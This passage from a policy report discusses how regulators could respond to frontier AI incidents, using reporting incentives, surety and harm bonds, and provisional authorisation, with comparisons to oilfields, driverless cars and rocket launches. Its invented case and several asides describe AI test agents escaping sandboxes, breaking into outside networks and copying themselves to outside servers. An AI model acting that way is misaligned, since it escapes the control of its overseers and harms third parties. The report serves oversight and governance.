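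The phases describe a kind of incident across an industry, not the conduct of one developer, so they cannot replace the factors above, but they could set the starting point on the ladder. If agents were escaping from tests at several companies and nobody had a reliable fix, a regulator might begin each new case with an audit instead of the warning it would once have sent. It would have to announce this change in advance.

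### Automatic triggers or discretion

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, leaves open whether a disclosure should bring automatic consequences or only add to the evidence. Automatic triggers are quick and consistent, but they encourage companies to work around the wording. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, which some companies used to stay silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Companies can also evade vague duties. When American car safety rules were unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers gave evasive answers and denied that the faults concerned safety, though one later recalled vehicles for the same fault.

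A stronger reason for caution is that an automatic penalty discourages reporting. If every report of a lost agent led to a month's suspension, developers would report fewer lost agents.

It makes sense, then, to automate the least burdensome measures and have an official decide on the rest. Once an incident is reported, the developer could automatically have to preserve its logs and answer questions. If an agent is still at large, the developer could automatically have to halt that test until it has contained the agent. To prevent the delays that let failing banks stay open, the law could also require the regulator to explain in writing any decision not to act after a listed trigger occurs.

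Technical safeguards are a separate matter. The Future Society recommends that developers build versions of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to stop trading when prices fall too far. A system that cuts off a test agent the moment the agent contacts an outside address works within seconds, and nobody has to be accused of anything.

### Due process

Due process means the procedures that protect a company from arbitrary official action. They also make a regulator's threats more believable, because a court is less likely to overturn a careful order.

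An order should begin with written findings that explain what happened, which factors the regulator relied on, why a milder measure would not be enough, and what would end the order. The developer should then have a short period to correct factual errors before the findings become final. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose the same for audits, with a safeguard against the company influencing the conclusions. In an emergency, the regulator can issue the order first and take corrections afterward.

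The regulator should bear the burden of proof when it moves a developer up the ladder, but the standard of proof should depend on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a two-week halt to cyber tests costs $50 million and would prevent a repeat that does $5 billion of harm. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of a repeat in those two weeks exceeds 1 per cent, so requiring proof that a repeat was more likely than not would be far too strict. If withdrawing the model would cost $3 billion, the chance of a $5 billion accident that only withdrawal could prevent would have to exceed 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and no regulator could estimate such chances precisely, but by the same reasoning a short pause should require less evidence than a permanent ban.

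Appeals need to be fast, because a developer that wins after a year has already lost its sales. The order should normally stay in force during the appeal, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, since an agent with access to a hospital network could do harm before the court rules. Expiry dates protect the developer if the regulator forgets about the case. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and they suggest new reviews after serious incidents or major releases. Orders should work similarly, so that a restriction based on one model's behaviour needs fresh evidence before it applies to a very different successor.

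#### Rules for stepping down

A developer has little reason to repair anything if it cannot tell what would lift the restriction. Sensible rules for stepping down would include these:

- The developer proves the repair, because it holds the evidence. An outsider then repeats the test that failed.
- A quiet period is not enough. A developer that stops testing, or stops looking, will have no incidents to report.
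- The regulator answers a request to step down by a fixed date, and gives reasons if it refuses.
- Permission returns in stages. Tests on a physically separate network might resume first, and tests with limited internet access some weeks later.
- If the repair stops working, the developer goes back up without the regulator having to wait for another incident.

Candour can shorten this process but should not replace it. An honest developer with an open connection still has an open connection.

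### Why a developer might stay silent

All of these triggers depend on the regulator hearing about the incident. Let *R* be what a report costs the developer in lost customers, legal claims and official attention. If it conceals the incident, investigators find out with probability *q*, and the developer then pays *R* plus a penalty *F*. A developer that cares only about expected cost will report if

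*R* ≤ *q*(*R* + *F*), which means *F* ≥ *R*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If *R* = $30 million and *q* = 0.2, both invented figures, the penalty must be at least $30 million × 0.8/0.2 = $120 million. The table shows how much this minimum depends on the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if a report costs $30 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | $270 million |
| 20% | $120 million |
| 50% | $30 million |
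| 80% | $7.5 million |
| 97% | About $0.9 million |

California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Under that cap, with a one-in-five chance of discovery, concealment costs 0.2 × $31 million = $6.2 million on average, so the developer saves $23.8 million by staying silent. A $1 million penalty would induce a report only if reporting cost $250,000 or less. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would reach the necessary $120 million after 120 days of silence.

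The calculation leaves out two things that favour reporting: staff may be honest, and customers may punish a cover-up more than the original mistake, which has the same effect as a larger *F*. It also assumes that the developer knows about the incident, but OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. Very large penalties for concealment could make such ignorance more common by giving a company a reason not to look. Wei and Heim note that firms which fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Any duty to report therefore has to come with a duty to monitor tests and keep logs.

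### What might raise reporting

A regulator can encourage developers to report incidents by treating those that report more leniently, making unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, or punishing concealment more severely. The evidence for each approach is uneven, and almost none of it comes from AI.

#### Leniency and safe harbours

Leniency reduces the penalty for a developer that reports promptly. A safe harbour goes further: it is a legal guarantee that certain conduct, or the contents of a report, will not bring a particular kind of liability. In the example with a $1 million cap, these measures would have to cut the cost of reporting from $30 million to $6.2 million. That would be difficult, because customers may still leave even if the regulator waives its fine.

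Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings. This is encouraging, but it measures what doctors said they would do, and a doctor's fears differ from those of a company with shareholders. Proposals for AI vary in what they would protect:

- Abraham and colleagues suggest liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.
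- The Future Society wants protection from antitrust law, so that rivals can exchange details of incidents and repairs.
- Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice, while taking care not to leave a gap in liability.

A safe harbour for developers that report serious incidents should be narrow. It could stop a regulator from using a developer's report to seek a fine, but the regulator could still order repairs and use evidence it found elsewhere. Victims should still be able to claim compensation. Otherwise, the software company in the invented case would have to bear its own losses because the developer had reported the incident.

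#### Confidential reporting in aviation

The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The volume suggests that people trust the system, and Wei and Heim say it has revealed hazards that no other source had. But the total does not show how many people would have reported without these protections.

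Confidentiality and a neutral host are not enough to make a reporting system work. The American railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Aviation also had early support from the industry, and some of its other reporting schemes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. AI developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

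Confidential reporting would probably suit near misses best. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI is at all similar, most of the lessons will come from events that a law on serious incidents wouldn't cover.

#### Separate investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents but cannot regulate anyone. Outside experts and the companies involved can take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim say that access to information about the accident makes companies more willing to do so. This is evidence of better cooperation after a publicly known accident, but it does not show that hidden incidents become known.

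Existing government institutions could host such a body. The Future Society observes that national AI safety institutes have technical skill but no enforcement powers, while regulators often have enforcement powers but lack technical skill. An institute could investigate an incident and publish its cause, and the regulator could then decide what to order. Without a legal right to the logs, the institute would depend on the developer's goodwill, as METR and Redwood did.

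#### Whistleblowers and other witnesses

Whistleblowers make discovery more likely. If they raised its probability from 20 to 60 per cent in the example, the necessary penalty would fall from $120 million to $20 million. The Future Society recommends protecting staff who report hazards as well as harm, and voiding non-disclosure agreements that would stop them. It does not estimate how many more reports this would bring, and Wei and Heim leave AI whistleblowing out of their review. They do find that fear of reprisal is a main reason individuals stay silent, and that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. Anonymity may not protect an engineer on a team of six, because a manager could guess who wrote the report.

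Other witnesses can also report incidents. Airlines and airports report most collisions between aircraft and wildlife, but a study that Wei and Heim cite found that air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent. For AI, the obvious witnesses are the organisations that agents break into, cloud providers and testing contractors. A regulator that compared their reports with the developer's would catch some omissions without anyone having to risk their job.

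#### Clear duties

The best numbers concern mandates. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), who found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Data breach complaints fell by 13.1 per cent where states closed the encryption loophole. Both figures measure harm rather than reporting, and companies may have improved their security for other reasons, but the results suggest that a clear duty with few exceptions can change behaviour. However, participants in The Future Society's discussion warned that purely mandatory systems can lead companies to file poor reports just to comply.

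A country could therefore run a mandatory channel for serious incidents and a confidential one for near misses, each with a different body receiving the reports. The law would have to state that filing a confidential report does not satisfy the duty to report a serious incident. Otherwise, a developer whose agent had shut down a hospital could call the event a near miss, file it confidentially and claim the protection given to confidential reports.

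## How would a bond or surety work after an incident?

A developer may lose interest in its corrective action plan once its customers stop asking questions. A bond gives it a financial reason to carry out the plan. None of the AI laws and bills covered earlier expressly lets a regulator demand a bond, so the evidence on bonds comes from other industries, mainly oil and gas.

### The parties and the money

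A surety bond has three parties. The *principal* (here the developer) owes the duty, and the *obligee* (the regulator) is the party to whom it is owed. The *surety*, usually an insurance company, promises to pay the obligee up to a maximum sum if the principal fails. In the invented case, the steps might be:

1. The regulator approves a plan for a physically separate test network and sets a bond of $200 million.
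2. A surety examines the developer's accounts, charges an annual fee and has the developer sign an agreement to repay anything the surety pays out. It may also demand collateral, which is cash or property that it can keep if the developer does not repay.
3. The surety issues the bond, and the developer starts work.
4. If an outside tester confirms the repair, the regulator releases the bond, and the developer has lost only the fees.
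5. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator makes a claim. The surety checks the claim, pays it and then collects the money from the developer.

A surety bond differs from insurance mainly in that the surety has the right to collect from the developer. The table compares both with two simpler forms of security.

| Form | Who provides the money | What happens after a breach | Who finally bears the loss |
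|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The developer, in advance | The regulator keeps the cash | The developer |
| Letter of credit | A bank | The bank pays when the regulator presents the agreed documents | The developer, unless it cannot repay the bank |
| Surety bond | A surety | The surety investigates the claim, then pays | The developer, unless it cannot repay the surety |
| Insurance | An insurer | The insurer pays for losses that the policy covers | Mostly the insurer |

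Cash is the safest form for the regulator and usually the most expensive for the developer. If the developer could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, a $200 million deposit that pays no interest costs it $10 million a year, while a surety bond at 1 per cent a year would cost $2 million. A letter of credit is quick to collect because the bank checks only the documents, and the regulator and developer can argue about the claim after payment. With a surety bond, that dispute is usually settled before the regulator is paid.

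A bond can secure two different duties. The developer forfeits a performance bond if it does not complete its repairs. A harm bond pays victims if the developer causes damage and does not pay for it.

### Performance bonds

Suppose the separate test network costs $50 million. A developer that thinks only of money will build it if the expected forfeiture is at least as large. With a $200 million bond and a probability *q* that the regulator catches an unfinished repair, the condition is

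*q* × $200 million ≥ $50 million, which means *q* ≥ 25%.

If the chance of being caught is lower, the developer is better off taking the risk. The regulator could require a larger bond, such as $500 million if the chance is 10 per cent, but better inspection is usually cheaper. If an outside tester repeats the failed test on a fixed date, *q* may be close to 100 per cent, and a bond slightly above $50 million is enough.

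The surety's own money does little to create this incentive. A developer with $2 billion in assets has to repay the surety, so it expects to lose the $200 million itself. The surety's promise matters if the developer runs out of money before the regulator makes a claim. The surety also screens companies, because it does not want to issue a bond to one it expects to default.

If a mine owner walks away, the state can use the owner's performance bond to hire another company to restore the land. A bond for an AI developer would work differently, because a regulator cannot easily hire another company to rebuild the developer's test network or retrain its model. That company would need the developer's servers, weights and staff. Forfeiting the bond would therefore punish the developer without fixing the failure, so the regulator should set the bond high enough to make the developer act, which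 may be much more than the repairs cost. A developer that forfeits its bond should still have to make the repairs, and the regulator should also suspend the developer's tests. Otherwise a rich developer could forfeit $200 million to keep its old network.

The "penal sum" of a bond is often just the most the surety will pay, and the obligee, here the regulator, has to prove a loss to collect any of it. A regulator may have lost nothing when a developer leaves a network unrepaired, so the law would have to state that the full sum, or a fixed share for each missed stage, is due as soon as the developer misses the deadline.

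### Harm bonds

Harm bonds address Shavell's problem of the company that can cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million of expected harm a year, so society should want it. A developer with only $2 billion at stake saves 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million and will not pay for it. To change its choice, the amount at stake would have to reach

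$30 million ÷ 0.005 = $6 billion.

With a $4 billion bond, victims could collect $6 billion after an accident, but the developer would still lose only $2 billion. The developer would pay its $2 billion and the surety would pay the other $4 billion. The surety would have a right to repayment, but that right would be worthless because the developer would have nothing left.

The surety's money changes the developer's choice only if the surety's terms depend on the developer's precautions. The surety expects to lose 1% × $4 billion = $40 million a year if the developer is careless, and $20 million if it is careful. The table shows the developer's expected yearly costs if the surety charges exactly its expected loss, with no markup for expenses or profit.

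| Arrangement | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | $20m own losses | $10m own losses + $30m precaution = $40m | Skips it |
| $4 billion bond, fee fixed at $40m | $20m + $40m fee = $60m | $10m + $30m + $40m fee = $80m | Skips it |
| $4 billion bond, fee follows the risk | $20m + $40m fee = $60m | $10m + $30m + $20m fee = $60m | Breaks even |

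A bond slightly larger than $4 billion would make the precaution worthwhile. The surety could also keep its fee fixed and ask a careful developer for $500 million less collateral. If tying up money costs 4 per cent a year, the lower collateral would save the developer the same $20 million a year.

All of this requires the surety to distinguish a developer with a 1 per cent annual chance of disaster from one with half that chance. It cannot do so from their records, because even the careless developer would have only one such accident a century on average. It would have to inspect the developer's precautions, as an insurer would also have to do to control its risk.

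A cash deposit avoids the need for inspection if shareholders fund it with new money. If they add $4 billion to the developer's existing $2 billion, they have $6 billion to lose. But at 4 per cent, tying up the $4 billion costs $160 million a year, more than five times the cost of the precaution. A deposit taken from the existing $2 billion doesn't increase what shareholders could lose, though it stops the company from spending the money before victims can claim it.

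### What happened in the oilfields

Legislation dating back to the 1920s requires American gas producers to post bonds before drilling, as Davis notes in *Modernizing Bonding Requirements for Natural Gas Producers*. The bonds mainly secure the producer's duty to plug a well at the end of its life, so that it doesn't leak oil, gas or salty water. If the owner has gone bankrupt by then, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to plug it.

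The best evidence on incentives comes from Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which uses Texas administrative records to study a requirement that took effect in 2001 and made it harder for drillers to escape liability through bankruptcy. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, firms had to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets, and the price depended on each driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety record. The harm bond needs the same kind of pricing.

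Boomhower compared small and large drillers before and after the change. Large companies could already pay for most of the damage they might cause, so the rule should have affected them little, and their violations of water protection rules did stay about the same in the two years after the change. Small drillers' violations fell noticeably over the same period. Many small firms also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

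The comparison is persuasive because both groups faced the same oil prices and inspectors, although something else that affected only small drillers in 2001 could explain part of the result. Part of the improvement came from bad firms leaving rather than from the remaining firms behaving better. That may be welcome in an industry with thousands of drillers, but if a bond drove out two of the six companies that can build frontier models, the other four would have even more power over their regulator.

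Bonds could still matter for frontier developers even though large drillers did not react to them, because the effect depends on a company's size relative to the harm it could do. A developer with $2 billion that might cause a $10 billion loss is in the same position as a small driller.

#### Bonds that were too small

Elsewhere, bonds have often been too small to cover the costs they were meant to secure. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11, the required amounts did not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* looked at large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The drillers had $281 million in bonds, less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they expected to owe for environmental damage. Public Citizen campaigns against the industry, but the comparison uses the companies'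 own estimates.

Despite its early success, Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, and another 159,000 inactive wells could join them, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the clean-up bill at $202 million, also a record, and attributes it to more orphan wells, deeper ones and higher costs. These figures are consistent with Boomhower's findings on how drillers reacted to a new rule, but they suggest that a rule can improve conduct at first and still leave the public with a growing bill.

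Part of the explanation is that the formula for setting bonds is crude. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the size of a Texas bond depends on how many wells a company has. Ho found from detailed Kansas records that costs also vary with a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater, and recommends that bonds reflect these factors too. The number of models or users would be an equally crude measure for AI. For example, an unreleased model with no users took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

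Companies have also found ways to avoid the duty itself:

- They can postpone it. A well that still produces a little need not be plugged, and the non-profit Commission Shift has complained that operators can keep one going with "a teaspoon of crude". A developer could likewise keep a repair plan permanently "in progress", so the bond needs a final date.
- They can sell it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with low revenue are especially likely to change hands and to go to companies with low revenue. Wells that change hands produce about as much afterwards as others but are less likely to be plugged.

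The second problem could also arise in AI, because a developer could move its dangerous tests to a small subsidiary or a contractor with few assets. Anthropic has already used an outside company to run some of its tests. The regulator should therefore hold the original developer to its bond until the new operator posts its own.

### California's driverless cars

California already applies financial assurance to one kind of AI system. Before a company can test a self-driving car on public roads, it must show the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it can pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and damage to property. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) lets it choose between three forms of proof:

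- **Insurance** from an approved insurer.
- **A surety bond** for $5 million. The surety has to pay if the company fails to pay a final court judgment for an accident. The company may not deposit cash instead.
- **Self-insurance.** The company submits audited accounts that show a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years, or since it was founded if it is younger. It must have no unpaid final judgments from collisions.

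Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rules the state completed in April 2026 still accept all three. The rules also let the DMV take milder steps than suspending a permit, such as shrinking a company's fleet.

The DMV's bond is a harm bond, and a company needs it before testing rather than after an incident. One of its strengths is a clear condition, because a court decides whether the company owes money and how much. The bond also lasts as long as the permit unless the surety withdraws. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a revised draft of the rules, a company may not test without valid proof. A surety that lost confidence in a company could therefore stop its tests by withdrawing, if nobody else would cover the company.

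The $5 million requirement has weaknesses that would matter more for frontier AI. The amount is the same for a company with one test car as for one with hundreds, so it gives neither a reason to be more careful. Victims may wait years for a final judgment. A frontier developer could easily qualify for self-insurance at $5 million and would then have no surety or insurer monitoring it. In the invented case, a $5 million bond would cover the software company's $400,000 loss, but the developer could have paid that without a bond. A requirement for frontier AI could reuse the wording but would need a far larger amount.

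### Cash, disputes and wrongful seizure

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991 working paper; journal version 1993) responded to economists who were promoting bonds for innovations with uncertain effects. It drew on labour economics to identify the drawbacks of bonds, because that field had long studied workers who leave money with an employer as a guarantee of good work. Such a worker may not have the money, may disagree with the employer about whether the work was good, and may suspect the employer of inventing a fault to keep the deposit. AI developers required to post a bond would face the same three problems.

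One problem is that some developers lack the cash for a bond. Sureties charge financially weak companies more and may ask them for collateral equal to the whole bond, so the developers most likely to leave victims unpaid are also the least able to buy one. Because a small company can also train a dangerous model, it would be safer for the regulator to let it post the bond in instalments, and limit its tests until the last one arrives, than to require a smaller bond.

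The second problem is disagreement over whether the developer met the condition. A duty to "make the test network secure" could easily lead to a lawsuit. The developer and the regulator will find it easier to agree on whether an outside tester, given five days and the network plans, found a route to the internet. Emerick (2025), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, similarly warned that unclear definitions in a proposal to expand oil and gas bonds in New Mexico could become open-ended triggers for new financial demands. A surety has good reason to refuse to issue a bond if it cannot tell what would require it to pay.

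Wrongful seizure is a fault of the regulator, and it weakens the incentive as well as being unfair. Let *w* be the chance that the regulator wrongly seizes the $200 million from a developer that did complete the repair. Completing it then costs $50 million + *w* × $200 million, so the developer will do so only if

*q* ≥ 25% + *w*.

If *w* is 10 per cent, the regulator has to catch at least 35 per cent of failures to get the same repair. A regulator that keeps forfeited money in its own budget will look biased even when it is right, so the money should go to the treasury or to a fund for victims. A neutral expert should settle disputes about the test while the bond stays in force.

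### Setting the amount and the release date

Regulators can set the amount of a performance bond with some confidence. They need to know the cost of the repair, which the developer and an engineer can estimate, and the chance of detecting a failure, which they can raise by paying for better tests.

The size of a harm bond depends on how much the precaution reduces the risk, which nobody knows. The $6 billion in the example is based on the precaution cutting the yearly risk by half a percentage point. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth of a point, the developer would need $30 billion at stake. Perrings explains in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that an activity without precedent has no past outcomes from which to work out probabilities, and the only information comes from experiments run beforehand. Perrings (1989) adds in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research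 in Innovative Activities* that companies have little private incentive to look for the harms such an activity might cause.

A bond could supply some of that incentive if the amount fell when a developer produced good evidence that the risk was lower. Similarly, a bill in the Texas Legislature (2001) set security at $250,000 for some oil and gas companies but let the state accept less from those that could show their operations warranted it. An AI regulator would need an outsider to check the evidence, because a discount worth millions would also give developers a reason to produce flattering tests.

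Deciding when to release the bond raises a similar problem of evidence. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, American regulators return a coal mine operator's bond in stages. The operator can recover 60 per cent once it has refilled and regraded the land, more when plants have taken root, and the rest only after a further period of at least five years, or ten in dry regions. Staged release gives the operator some cash for the later work while keeping the rest of its bond at risk.

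A five-year wait is too long for a test network that may change every few months. The regulator might instead return half the bond when an outsider confirms the repair, and the rest after a second, unannounced test later in the year. A period without breaches would be weak evidence of a repair, even if the developer kept testing. If breaches occur independently at Anthropic's rate of one in 47,000 runs, a developer that repaired nothing would still have about an 81 per cent chance of completing 10,000 runs without a breach. That chance would fall to 5 per cent only after roughly 140,000 runs.

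### Bonds for AI, and harm that money cannot repair

Searches of the web and research papers found no proposal to make AI developers post a bond after an incident, though some proposals use similar terms for other things. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for "independent assurance", but this means checking that developers meet safety standards, not a financial guarantee.

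*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes the most similar scheme, in which every AI developer would have to pay the government a fee and the government would cover losses that private insurers won't. The fee would depend on risk, as estimated by surveys of experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. Unlike the price of the harm bond, the fee would fall when a developer takes precautions. But the developer would pay from the start rather than after an incident, and would not get the money back for good behaviour.

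In autumn 2026, an opinion article in Common Dreams, an American news site, objected to relying on bonds, insurance and compensation funds because they assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which it says is not true of a catastrophe. It calls for federal licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to halt development, together with insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms.

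Harm bonds are inadequate for catastrophes. No sum compensates people who have died, and a $6 billion bond would be of little use after a pandemic that cost trillions. The incentive also fails at that scale, and a surety facing such a claim might go bankrupt. This is less of a problem for performance bonds, which secure work that has to happen before the catastrophe. If an agent had copied itself to outside servers, for example, the regulator could immediately suspend all similar tests and demand a bond to make sure that the developer finds and deletes every copy by a fixed date. The suspension would have to stay in place until someone had checked that the copies were gone, however large the bond.

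## How would provisional authorisation work after an incident?

A suspension stops a dangerous activity, but it also stops the tests that could show whether the developer has fixed the problem. A provisional authorisation lets some of that work resume, and it has to settle five points:

1. What the developer may do. Training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it to a few customers and giving it tools such as a web browser are separate activities, and the regulator can allow one without the others.
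2. How long the permission lasts.
3. What conditions apply in the meantime, such as constant monitoring or a limit on the number of users.
4. What evidence would widen the permission.
5. What happens on the last day if the regulator has not made a decision.

A provisional authorisation puts time pressure on the developer, who has to stop when it expires unless the regulator has renewed it. A provisional suspension puts that pressure on the government, because the developer has to stop only until the order expires, unless the government has renewed or replaced it. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day orders work this way. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, would give the government much less time, with emergency orders lapsing after 72 hours unless officials had asked a court to extend them.

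### Licences and powers to restrict

Provisional authorisation is possible only where a developer needs permission to act. In California and New York, developers do not need approval to run a test, so state officials have nothing to grant provisionally. A legislature can change this by requiring a licence, which the regulator can narrow after an incident. Or it can allow the activity by default and let the regulator restrict it on evidence of danger, as the European Commission can with models on the EU market. The second approach places less burden on developers that have no incidents, but the regulator has to justify a restriction before it can start relaxing it.

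Licensing was a prominent proposal in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) considered requiring licences to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them. It presented licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisory authority that could penalise companies. It also described a range of outcomes after a risk assessment, from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release. Developers would repeat the assessment if they learned something significant about a model after release, and an incident would be an obvious reason to do so.

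ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written after the Seoul AI summit of 2024, went further and proposed three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ operations, whose developers would need a risk plan that includes shutdown procedures;
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers;
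- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not make it significantly more capable.

A data centre at the compute threshold would need about three years to train a model at the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover many sites that could not produce a frontier model alone. But the licence could help to enforce an expiry date, because a data centre operator could cut off computing access for a developer whose permission had expired.

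None of the laws and bills compared earlier adopted a general licence of this kind. By 2026, the argument had shifted to whether the government should be able to stop a release. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two company proposals from that June. OpenAI proposed compulsory government tests before release but would let the developer decide whether to release the model. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed in August that the Trump administration was already preventing releases regularly, using criteria the administration had not specified. If that is right, American developers faced something like licensing, but without published conditions for regaining permission.

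### Driverless cars in California

California requires permits for driverless cars. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. It did not want to do either, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

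On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged them 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October. Its grounds included that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise had allegedly paused its video of the crash before it showed the dragging.

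The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit with no set end date, but it told the company how to apply for reinstatement and let it keep testing with a safety driver. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service. Pony.AI, which also lost its permit after a crash, got it back about a year later on condition that a safety driver was in the car.

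Halving Cruise's fleet reduced the number of cars that could have an accident, but did not change how a car behaved after hitting someone. Conditions on an AI developer could fail in the same way. For example, limiting the number of test runs would not close an open connection.

The DMV gained milder powers in April 2026. It can now limit where, when and in what weather a company's cars drive, how fast they go and how many there are, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also require a safety driver. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose a restriction immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. Less urgent suspensions need 30 days' notice and must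 wait longer if the DMV has not held a requested hearing and decided by then, so official delay hurts the company only when the danger is imminent.

To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. Once the California DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rules set no end date for permits or restrictions.

New entrants also advance in stages. The maker of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. These distances are too short to reveal much about rare disasters. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so a car ten times as dangerous would still have a more than 99 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, and an AI regulator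 would need one for the same reason.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers a wider range of responses. The government can order a company to comply, order it to put right or compensate for the harm it has caused, fine it, and vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A compensation order would help the software company in the invented case. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. In 2025, the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how officials use these powers together.

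### Rockets after a failed launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American rocket launches. After a mishap, such as losing a rocket or dropping debris outside the planned area, that type of rocket stays grounded until the FAA finds that nothing connected with the mishap endangers the public. The FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* describes two ways to resume launches. The FAA can accept the operator's final report, after which the operator makes the necessary repairs. Or the operator can ask to fly while the investigation is still open. It must show that it has taken steps to prevent a repeat, and either that the mishap did not endanger the public or that it has sufficiently reduced the danger. The FAA also considers how well the operator's safety staff performed and whether its earlier safety analyses still hold.

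SpaceX has used both routes for Starship, its largest rocket.

| Mishap | How Starship returned to flight | Next flight |
|---|---|---|
| First flight, April 2023 | Investigation closed; 63 corrective actions; changed licence | Both stages exploded |
| Flight 7, early 2025 | Investigation still open | Broke up in flight |
| Flight 8, early 2025 | Investigation still open; stricter launch conditions | Upper stage lost, but debris stayed in the planned area |
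| Flight 12, May 2026 | Investigation closed in July; four corrective actions | Planned for three days later |

In 2023, the FAA said that closing the investigation did not itself allow SpaceX to launch, because the company still had to make the repairs that affected public safety and have its licence changed. After Flight 7, the FAA departed from its earlier practice with Starship by letting SpaceX return to flight while the investigation continued, according to FLYING's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight*. The FAA apparently accepted that the mishap had not endangered the public, although aircraft had to divert. The next rocket also broke up, and debris from the two flights closed airspace as far north as Orlando, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’*.

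For Flight 9, the FAA again let Starship fly before closing the investigation, but on stricter terms. Via Satellite (2025) reports that the area the FAA kept clear of aircraft grew to about 1,600 nautical miles. The Spokesman-Review attributes the larger area to SpaceX's first reuse of a booster, and reports that SpaceX also had to launch outside peak air traffic hours and carry $500 million of liability insurance. The upper stage was lost again, but the FAA found that all the debris fell inside the designated areas, with no reports of injuries, according to Ex Terra's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*.

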